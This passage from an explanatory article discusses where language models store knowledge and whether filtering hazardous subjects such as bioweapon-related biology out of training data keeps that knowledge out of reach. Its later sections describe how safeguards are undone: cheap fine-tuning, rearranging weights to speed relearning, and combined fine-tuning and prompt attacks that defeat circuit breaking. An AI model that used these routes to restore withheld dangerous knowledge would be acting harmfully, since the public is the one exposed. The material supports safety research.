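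Even that sorting is a matter of degree. At the input to one MLP layer, the flattest half of the directions was 23% more active on memorised passages than on other text, while the most curved tenth was 26% more active on the other text, but both groups were active on both kinds of text. Goodfire describes the edit as heavy-handed and the method as "not yet mature". The researchers changed only MLP layers, so the results also don't show how much knowledge the attention layers hold.

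### More parameters for facts, more data for code

Scaling experiments can't show where a network keeps anything, but they can show whether facts and other abilities depend on the same resources. For a fixed amount of computing power, developers have to choose between a larger model and more training text. The computation is roughly

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 400 million parameters on 2.5 billion.

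Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tried many combinations of model size and amount of training text at nine compute budgets, with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured how well each model predicted the right answers on 19 sets of factual questions and programming tasks. The standard practice is to choose the model with the lowest average loss on general text. The best model for factual questions was larger than that one, while the best model for programming was smaller and trained on more text.

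The training data might explain why factual questions favored larger models than code did, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues tested this at the smallest budget by varying both shares widely. Increasing the share of relevant data raised the best model size for both skills. But when the share of code in one mixture matched the share of fact-rich text in another, the best model for factual questions still had more parameters. This is probably because code is easier to compress. A few rules of syntax apply to millions of programs, while knowing who runs one company doesn't help predict who runs another. However, Roberts and colleagues use code as a stand-in for reasoning, and programming also requires facts about languages and libraries.

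*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) separated the resources in another way, using a *mixture of experts*. Each layer of such a model has several MLPs, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them, in this case two. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but hardly changes the number active for each token.

In one study, models first memorised phone books of invented five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The largest book a model could memorise depended on its total number of parameters, even when only 2 of 64 experts were active at a time. Models also had to find the shortest path between two points in unfamiliar networks of 50 points. Adding experts helped little with this task, but widening the whole model, which also increases the active parameters, helped consistently.

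Jelassi and colleagues trained models on about 65 billion tokens of text or mathematics. Scores on factual questions tracked the total number of parameters, but on common sense and mathematics, mixtures of experts did worse than ordinary models with the same total. Against ordinary models of equal perplexity, the mixtures scored higher on factual questions and about the same on reasoning. Two models can thus have the same average loss but different amounts of knowledge.

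Lee and colleagues cite this work to support their view that MLP layers hold knowledge. It shows that extra MLP parameters are good at storing facts. But widening an ordinary model enlarges the attention and MLP layers together, so the work doesn't show that reasoning happens in the attention layers.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

Jelassi and colleagues use a counting argument to show a limit on how much any network can memorise. A network with W parameters of c bits each has at most 2^(cW) possible settings, so it can't store more than cW bits.

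An eight-digit phone number takes log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6 bits. A million of them take 26.6 million bits, so a network with 16 bits per parameter needs at least 1.7 million parameters to store them, plus whatever it needs to process the names. Real networks need more, because training doesn't make full use of every bit.

Suppose a network stores two bits per parameter. A model with a billion parameters, the size Karpathy guesses for a cognitive core, could then hold two billion bits, or about 75 million phone numbers. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought there were at most a few million things that a writer can assume readers know. If three million such things took 100 bits each, they would fill 150 million parameters, or 15% of the model.

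The 100 bits are a guess, and common sense requires more than storing separate facts, because a model has to recognise each fact in many wordings and combine it with others. Still, the calculation suggests that a small model has room for a wide range of common knowledge, and that it would save most of its space by leaving out specialist details.

### A difference of degree

No experiment so far has found a sharp boundary between knowledge and competence inside a network. Separation by curvature comes closest to being usable, but it splits both categories. It groups two-digit sums with the names of chief executives, and the largest cities of countries with logic.

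This is partly encouraging for a developer who wants to remove dangerous biology, since few texts depend on it. But a laboratory method that few texts use may lie among the same flat directions as many harmless skills, and the edit can't separate them. Filtering the training text gives developers more control, because they can sort documents by subject before training.

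## What a model loses when knowledge is left out of its training text

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from a corpus of educational web text to measure what a model loses when a subject is left out. Medicine was their *forget domain*, the subject they wanted the model not to know. Everything else was the *retain domain*, including biology, which was the hardest subject to protect because it overlaps so much with medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects because the models they could afford to train would have learned too little about those subjects for filtering to make a visible difference.

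They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of the corpus. Their definition of medicine covered symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. They chose this definition mostly because it matched the medical exams they used as tests, so the exam results may slightly overstate how well the filter works.

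### Filtering documents or tokens

Earlier filtering experiments removed whole documents. This is wasteful, since an article about indoor farming may mention salmonella in only one sentence. Rathi and Radford found that only 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but about half of the tokens in those were not medical. A document filter therefore discards these tokens needlessly, and it still misses the medical sentences in the documents it keeps.

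So they also filtered individual tokens, in two ways:

| Method | What the model sees of a medical phrase | Does it learn to predict the phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Nothing if the filter drops the document, otherwise everything | Only in the documents that remain |
| Token filtering by loss masking | The whole phrase | No |
| Token filtering by removal | A placeholder instead of each token | No |

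Loss masking keeps the surrounding text readable, but the model may partly learn what the medical words mean from seeing them in context. Removing the words prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Billions of tokens are too many to label by hand, so Rathi and Radford started from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They had Claude pick out the medical features in an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model, which gave them 600. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

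Running this on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computer security.

### What the models forgot

Models trained on either kind of filtered text scored about what random guessing would score on two medical exams, one Indian and one American. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable drop in other subjects, except for a slight one in biology after token filtering.

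They also asked the 1.8-billion-parameter models common health questions. Models trained with token filtering gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One filtered model's answer to how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Another's answer to how to tell a cold from Covid described a cold as a lack of heat.

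These answers have the tone and layout of helpful advice, so the model kept a general skill while losing the facts it needed. But filtering tokens also hurt general skills on medical questions, where the filtered models were three to four times less likely to write fluent English or to address the question. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on ordinary instructions, so a model that lacks a subject's vocabulary evidently has trouble forming sentences about that subject.

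### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Exam scores can't fall below guessing, so Rathi and Radford also compared how well the models predicted medical text. They took the loss of a filtered model and worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The *compute slowdown* is the ratio of the two:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

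For the largest models, the slowdown on medicine was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

A rough calculation converts these ratios into model sizes. A standard rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a model with N parameters needs about 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Dividing the computation by 7,000 therefore divides the model size by √7,000, or about 84. By this estimate, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, while the equivalent for document filtering is about 330 million. The 22-million estimate is below the smallest model that Rathi and Radford list in these experiments, which had 61 million parameters, so the factor of 7,000 is less certain than the large gap between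 the two methods.

The ratio also makes the difference in loss seem larger than it is. If each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold increase cuts it by only about a third, because 7,000 ≈ 10^3.85 and 0.9^3.85 ≈ 0.67.

The slowdown grew with model size, which Rathi and Radford describe as filtering becoming more effective with scale. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but unfiltered models improved faster, so the gap widened. Whether a model can help with a weapon depends more on how much it knows than on how far it trails an unfiltered model.

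### Stray phrases and wrong labels

Document filtering does so much worse partly because a model can learn from short fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which contained a few words of French, such as a quoted saying. The model learned enough from these phrases to produce some basic French when prompted. To prevent this, a document filter would have had to discard a whole English article to remove one French sentence.

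For the same reason, labelling errors weaken filtering considerably. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, which kept some medical tokens in the training text and removed some harmless ones. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective, while further errors did less additional harm. Their best classifier still disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, so the reported slowdown was measured with a fair number of mistakes already present.

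Developers can compensate for a poor classifier by making it stricter. It then catches nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, and a large enough model can still learn biology from what remains, but performance drops somewhat on every subject. Starting the filter late also weakens it. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only 40% of the way through training, the slowdown was about ten times smaller.

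Even with perfect labels, the classifier could miss text that helps a model with medicine, because it looks for tokens *about* medicine. The influence studies described earlier suggest that such text could include documents that demonstrate a method without containing the answer.

Filtering has also had selective effects in a model trained on proteins rather than human language. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, leaving viral proteins out of ESM3-open's training data made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only slightly worse for other proteins.

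### Removing weapons knowledge

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a pretraining corpus (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). They trained pairs of models from scratch, one of each pair on the filtered corpus and the other on the unfiltered corpus, and tested them with multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

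Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so Chen and colleagues calculate the reduction relative to that:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The reduction of a third is a drop of 2.9 percentage points in a model that had scored only 8.7 points better than guessing. The drop is larger than the 0.4-point margin of error on each score, but it is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model with strong knowledge of the subject. The filtered model kept the other two thirds of its advantage over guessing, so it still had some knowledge of the subject.

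At the same strictness, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in natural science, general knowledge, code, prose or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. When they made the filter too strict, performance fell most in chemistry and biology. This fits the slight loss of biology in Rathi and Radford's models, and the expectation from the knowledge principle that leaving out one subject would weaken neighbouring ones, though the losses have been small so far.

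Of the classifiers Chen and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, was best at sorting test documents that a language model had written. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a small fine-tuned model for that and tried Claude as a second check. With the second check, filtering no longer lowered the score on weapons questions but raised it slightly. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

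Chen and colleagues also replaced the documents they removed, so both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. A developer who is running out of text couldn't do this. Mohri (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that a model does best without any quality filter when text is limited and there is enough computation. That study concerns junk rather than dangerous subjects, but it suggests that even poor text has some value once good text is scarce, so a model might lose more from a very strict safety filter than these experiments show.

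Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data for its open-weight model. This doesn't show how much the model lost, since companies rarely publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

Some subjects will be harder to isolate than weapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. It also lists as an open question whether filtering one subject can have large unintended effects on another.

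### A model that stops at 1930

Removing text about medicine or weapons from the training data leaves a model with nearly all of its other knowledge. *Vintage* language models, which are trained only on text from before a certain date, lose far more. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter vintage model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a model with the same architecture on modern web text, using the same amount of computation.

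In principle, talkie's training text contains nothing about digital computers, let alone the programming language Python. Levine and colleagues tested a series of vintage models and their web-trained twins on the HumanEval programming test, with a few random Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

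The vintage models solved far fewer problems than their twins, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

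The model changed only one character, but it was the right one. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, though with 100 attempts, luck could also have played a part. Still, a model trained on old books could copy the form of a language it had never seen and adapt it to a new purpose, which is the kind of general competence the structure hypothesis predicts.

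The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the twins were trained on a lot of Python from the web, so they depended much less on the examples. A twin trained on modern text without any code would be a fairer comparison.

In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer with the username ricdomolm fine-tuned both 13-billion-parameter models on the same 100,000 recorded attempts at software tasks. Talkie then solved 4.5% of the real software problems in a test and its twin solved 5.8%, with overlapping margins of error. Leaving computer science out of pretraining may therefore matter much less once a model gets enough specialised training. But both scores are so low that the test might not show even a large difference between the models.

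### How much of the gap is missing knowledge

On standard tests, talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge. Excluding questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

Levine and colleagues suspect that poor text quality causes part of the remaining gap. All their documents from before 1931 are scans, and the software that turns scans into text makes many mistakes, especially with complicated layouts. In a controlled test, a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. People also wrote about different subjects before 1931 than they do on the web. Because the twins differ in more than modern knowledge, the remaining gap can't measure what that knowledge is worth.

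In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) independently tested talkie against two modern models, GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Qwen3-4B from 2025. In one test, the models had to find the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. The researchers removed questions about modern topics, then had Claude rewrite about 2,000 of the rest in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

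| Test | talkie (13 billion parameters) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Qwen3-4B (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, easier questions | 55.8% | 50.8% | 77.4% |
| School science, harder questions | 35.6% | 28.2% | 51.6% |
| Everyday situations, modern wording | 51.2% | 48.2% | 66.2% |
| Everyday situations, old-fashioned wording | 52.3% | 41.2% | 54.0% |

Qwen's lead over talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2 when the wording was made old-fashioned. Much of Qwen's apparent advantage in common sense was familiarity with modern prose and settings. But the old-fashioned version should have favored talkie, and talkie still didn't beat Qwen, which has less than a third as many parameters.

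Training a model only on historical text doesn't make it an expert on the past. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models score over 90% on questions about knowledge of the past and on filling gaps in historical texts. Talkie, a model trained this way, is not particularly strong on these tests, but it beats GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical context. The reasoning models have many other advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus. Still, leaving out modern knowledge clearly didn't free enough capacity for talkie to overtake them on knowledge of the past.

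### Later events that slipped through

The experiments with talkie rely on the assumption that it has no knowledge of events after 1930, which isn't quite true. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

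Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but modern text can still get through because some modern documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Luo and colleagues found another source of modern text while training their model, TypewriterLM, on text from before 1914. Library catalogues may date a journal by the year it began, so volumes from decades later can pass the date filter. They traced their model's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this error.

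Little knowledge of events after the cutoff seems to leak into the training text. Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about historical events and used a modern model to grade the answers. When the grading ignored dates, talkie's answers showed knowledge of 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. When the answer also had to include the right year, the figures were 34.5% and 0.0%.

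A few leaked facts about postwar politics probably didn't help the model with Python. A leaked page of computer code would matter more, as GPT-2's French shows, but a test about historical events can't detect that kind of leak.

talkie is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can go without knowledge of a whole era and still learn to read, count and follow a pattern it has never met. It is much weaker evidence for competence without world knowledge. Text from before 1931 already covers algebra, logic, law, commerce and cooking, and a model trained on it knows a great deal about the world as it was.

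### Whether an ignorant model can refuse

A filtered model may still need to refuse questions about the missing subject, if only because its answers would be nonsense. Earlier work on toxic text suggested that training it to refuse would be difficult. Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which models that had seen less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. This fits Jurafsky and Martin's point that such models are worse at recognising toxicity.

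Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. They fine-tuned each model to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested it on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

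They attribute the difference from toxicity to how the model can recognise each kind of text. A model trained on almost no medical words can learn to refuse whenever it meets unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly uses words the model knows well from harmless contexts, so to recognise it the model has to understand how someone is using them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

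Another of their tests supports this explanation. Filtered models could tell medical tokens from other tokens nearly as well as the unfiltered model could, but small models trained with token filtering were much worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

Developers could therefore train a model to refuse all questions about a missing subject, but they couldn't easily train it to refuse questions about dangerous viruses while answering ones about migraines. The ordinary questions in the test were also general instructions with the medical ones taken out, so the result doesn't show whether the model would refuse a harmless question about cell biology because some of its words were unfamiliar.

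### Models trained on synthetic textbooks

Developers can also reduce the number of facts in a corpus without choosing a subject to remove. Since 2023, researchers at Microsoft have trained small models called Phi largely on textbooks and exercises written by other language models. These texts explain methods and provide practice in them, and they contain fewer of the incidental facts common on the web, such as who played whom in a film.

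The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic data. It was better at programming and mathematics than an earlier Phi model of similar size, which had also trained on web pages, but it scored about 15 points lower on trivia questions. Replacing half of the synthetic data with rewritten web pages recovered about half of that loss. This resembles the trade that Karpathy hopes for, with less knowledge and better problem-solving. But the models that wrote the synthetic data had learned from the web, and their knowledge shaped the explanations and the choice of exercises. The result therefore shows that a model can do well with fewer facts than the models that wrote its training text, which is weaker evidence than if it had learned from text written without that knowledge.

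The missing facts also led to invented answers. Phi-4 itself trained on a mixture of synthetic data, web text, code and books. Before fine-tuning, it answered nearly every question on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and got about 90% of them wrong. Microsoft then trained it to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly. The finished model declined about 80% of the questions and got about 16% wrong, but its share of correct answers also fell, from about 7% to 3%.

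## Whether withheld knowledge stays out of reach

Microsoft could train Phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer, but a person who wants a missing fact can still train the model further on the subject, paste the relevant text into the prompt, or hope the model can infer the answer from its remaining knowledge. Filtering prevents misuse only if all three approaches are difficult.

### A filter for text about biological threats

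*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough test of whether further training can restore withheld knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including text related to biological threats for some models and leaving it out for others.

The filter first runs a simple search for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, go straight into the corpus. A small classifier checks the rest and removes those it flags. Because it runs on so few documents, it uses less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model on the corpus.

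O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main part of training, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the search had flagged, about 8% of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific text, they used the same rule for one model and added the classifier for another. Adding the classifier reduced the share of documents dropped from 9.4% to 5.0%.

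O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each one. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

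Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. But the models were fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model answered half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

### What it costs to relearn a subject

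The filtered models were fine-tuned on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps, to test whether their ignorance would last. It lasted more than ten times longer than safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

One of those later safeguards, called circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of text on a chosen subject. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly undid it. People who adapt an open model for innocent purposes could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. The same fine-tuning did not change what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

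To further reduce the filtered models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude rewrite biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the training text. This often raised the models' scores instead, perhaps because text that merely sounds like biology helps a model guess.

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning use 305 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of the text the models had trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the price of one such run at about $50, for roughly ten hours on a single high-end chip. That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter had removed. Since almost anyone can afford the computation, the protection comes mostly from the difficulty of finding the right text and using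 it competently.

### Filtered models of genomes and proteins

Most genetic sequences are public, so finding the withheld data is less of an obstacle for biological models. The genome model Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion DNA letters, filtered to leave out viruses that can infect human cells. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this made the model worse at predicting such viruses. Two groups tested how well the filter holds up.

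Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. Median perplexity on 12 other such viruses fell from 3.83 to 3.55. Guessing among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4, so even after fine-tuning the model was only slightly better than guessing. Fine-tuning on viruses that infect bacteria instead lowered the median to 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

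Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could tell which mutations help the Covid virus evade antibodies. Its score was how often it ranked a mutation that helps above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning it scored 0.59, although it had never trained on the Covid virus. This was still much worse than an existing specialised tool, which scored 0.8.

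Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured how far relearning spreads between viruses. After they fine-tuned Evo 2 on some species of virus for less than an hour on one chip, its predictions for a closely related species were as good as those for ordinary DNA permitted in its training data. Predictions for a more distantly related group improved much less, by about 20% in one case and not significantly in another.

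They also compared the model's predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. After 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning, the average correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But a simple statistical readout of Evo 2's internal activity already reached 0.159 without any fine-tuning of the model. Evo 2 had evidently learned something relevant to viruses from the genes of other organisms, though its own predictions didn't show it. Wei and colleagues stress that correlations this low are of little practical use, so the result is better evidence about how well the filter works than about how dangerous the model is.

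Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the missing ability had come back. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* solves this by training protein models in pairs, one on a standard collection of proteins and the other on the same collection without viral proteins. The largest models had 3 billion parameters.

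After fine-tuning on the missing proteins, the filtered models matched their unfiltered counterparts. For the 3-billion-parameter models, this took 12 to 20 chip-hours ($47 to $79) and less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining. The smallest models caught up almost immediately.

The cost rose with model size. Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but they also had more to learn to match an unfiltered model of the same size, because unfiltered models gain more knowledge of viruses as they get larger. The second effect was larger. This gives some hope that filtering will be a bigger obstacle in much larger models, but a cost that starts below $80 would have to rise a long way to deter a determined person.

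### Training a model against a subject

Developers could also try to make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a web corpus. To push the model away from medicine, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that raised its loss on some of the removed documents. The ordinary steps repaired most of the damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

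They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
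| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, suppression resulted in 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. The model's general loss was almost the same as without filtering, but it did somewhat worse on biology questions.

The filtered model caught up after about one novel's worth of text. The suppressed model needed about 20 times as much, but that was still only 0.01% of the text it had trained on. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model's advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of the longest fine-tuning runs.

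Filtering looks much weaker here than in the work of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models withstood training on hundreds of millions of tokens. One likely reason is that the studies measured success differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer specialist questions. Glarou and Jaggi also used smaller models and a much broader subject.

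These results also give less reason to expect that withheld knowledge will be harder to recover in larger models. In the protein models, the number of tokens needed for recovery grew with model size, but here it fell slightly for document filtering. Medical papers are written in the same language as the rest of the corpus, so a larger model may need fewer tokens to learn them. Viral proteins may have less in common with the proteins that the filter left in. If so, the number of tokens needed for recovery depends on how much the missing subject has in common with the rest of the training data.

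Another of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments shows that judging a safeguard by how much knowledge a model appears to lack can be misleading. They normally kept separate running records of recent weight changes for ordinary training and for suppression. When the two shared a record in the smallest model, its loss on medical papers rose by 11 instead of 0.5, so it appeared to have far less medical knowledge. But nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model matched the unfiltered one after about as many tokens as it had needed with separate records.

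### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that no amount of ignorance at release can prove a model will relearn slowly. The paper measures ignorance by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a developer removes a set of documents before training, the finished weights contain no information about which documents were in that set, so the mutual information is zero.

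Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by a × b. The right answer is always the input itself, so the network needs a × b = 1. For an input of 1, the loss is

L = ½ (ab − 1)²

and one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights by

change in a = (1 − ab) × b  
change in b = (1 − ab) × a

If a starts at 0 and b at 1, the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the right answer. The first step adds 1 to a and nothing to b, which makes the product 1, and the network is then perfect. If a and b both start at 0, the output is also always zero, but no step changes either number. The starting outputs therefore don't show that the first network can learn the answer in one step while the second can never learn it by this method.

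The same thing can happen to a network that already does something useful. Two weights, a and b, have a product of 1 if they are 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. For a small learning rate, a training step changes the product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. So the second network adapts about 50 times faster, although both give identical answers before the step. Transformers also contain weights that multiply each other, so someone who has the weights can adjust them to change how fast the model learns without changing any of its answers.

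Rosati and colleagues tried this on the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. They gave each one the same short run of fine-tuning on WMDP-Bio questions, three times over, and report these averages:

| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with weights rearranged to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
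| Unfiltered, with weights rearranged to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rearranging the filtered model's weights let it catch up with the unfiltered model on the questions used in fine-tuning. Slowing down the unfiltered model made it do worse on new questions than the filtered model as released. So at least part of the gap that O'Brien and colleagues measured could depend on how the weights happened to be arranged.

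In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues go further and suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once the arrangement is taken into account. The table doesn't establish this, because it compares the filtered model in a fast arrangement with the unfiltered model in its original one. A fair comparison would use the fastest arrangement of each. On new questions, which test knowledge better, the filtered model was still 6 points behind, though scores varied by several points from run to run. Fine-tuning on test questions for a few hundred steps also differs from learning a subject from papers.

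The paper is more careful in its discussion, where it limits the conclusion to these runs and this amount of fine-tuning. It adds that filtering and unlearning may still be useful because they can slow an attack in practice. The exact mathematics also applies only to plain gradient descent, and other training algorithms need their own analysis. The argument does show that missing information alone cannot guarantee slow relearning. To guarantee that, a developer would have to show that relearning is slow in every arrangement an attacker could easily reach.

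A simpler reason that removing documents can't guarantee much is that the mutual information calculation covers only those documents, not everything else that would help someone learn what was in them. A student who knows chemistry and cell biology but has never opened a virology textbook would learn virology much faster than one who knows neither. A filtered model that keeps the neighbouring subjects has the same advantage, and developers want it to keep them because they are useful.

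### Facts supplied in the prompt

Fine-tuning takes some skill, but anyone can paste a document into a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied this way, with 1,000 questions that Claude wrote from the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly without the summary, but both they and the unfiltered model did well with it, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them when a prompt supplies them.

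Claude was told to write questions that an untrained person could easily answer from the summary. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can find a stated fact, which is much easier than applying an unfamiliar laboratory method. If Hirsch's point about novices applies to models, missing background would make applying such a method harder, but nobody has yet measured how much harder for filtered models of current ability.

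The effect of withholding knowledge will probably shrink as general competence improves. To use a document, a model has to find the relevant passage, keep track of what the terms refer to, infer rules from examples and combine several steps. Researchers hope to teach these abilities with brackets, stacks and automata. A model that reads better can also make up for missing background by reading more, starting with a textbook. Karpathy's cognitive core is the extreme case, because its developers would design it to look up whatever it doesn't know. The better it did this, the less the omitted facts would matter, as long as the user could supply them.

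O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model may add little for a user who can already search for dangerous information. That is true if the user can understand what they find. A user who can't would still benefit from an explanation, and a model that understands the material better than the user can give one even if it has only just read it.

Circuit breaking helps when the prompt supplies the withheld information. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did poorly on the questions even with the summary in the prompt. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text in the prompt. Such an attack therefore remains possible on a model with public weights.

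A company that keeps its weights private has more options, since it controls what reaches the prompt. It could train one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts. The model's ability to use facts it never learned is an advantage here, because those users can have the knowledge without the company training a second model. The company would still have to stop other users from bringing their own documents.

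Some biological models can also look up related sequences while making a prediction. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* warns that filtering may work less well for these models, but it did not test any of them.

### Working out what was left out

A model might also infer a withheld fact, because a filter that removes documents stating the fact may leave others that hint at it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can put such hints together.

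In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a name such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from it, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so they wouldn't match figures the model had memorised. A few of these distances together identify the place, though no single statement does.

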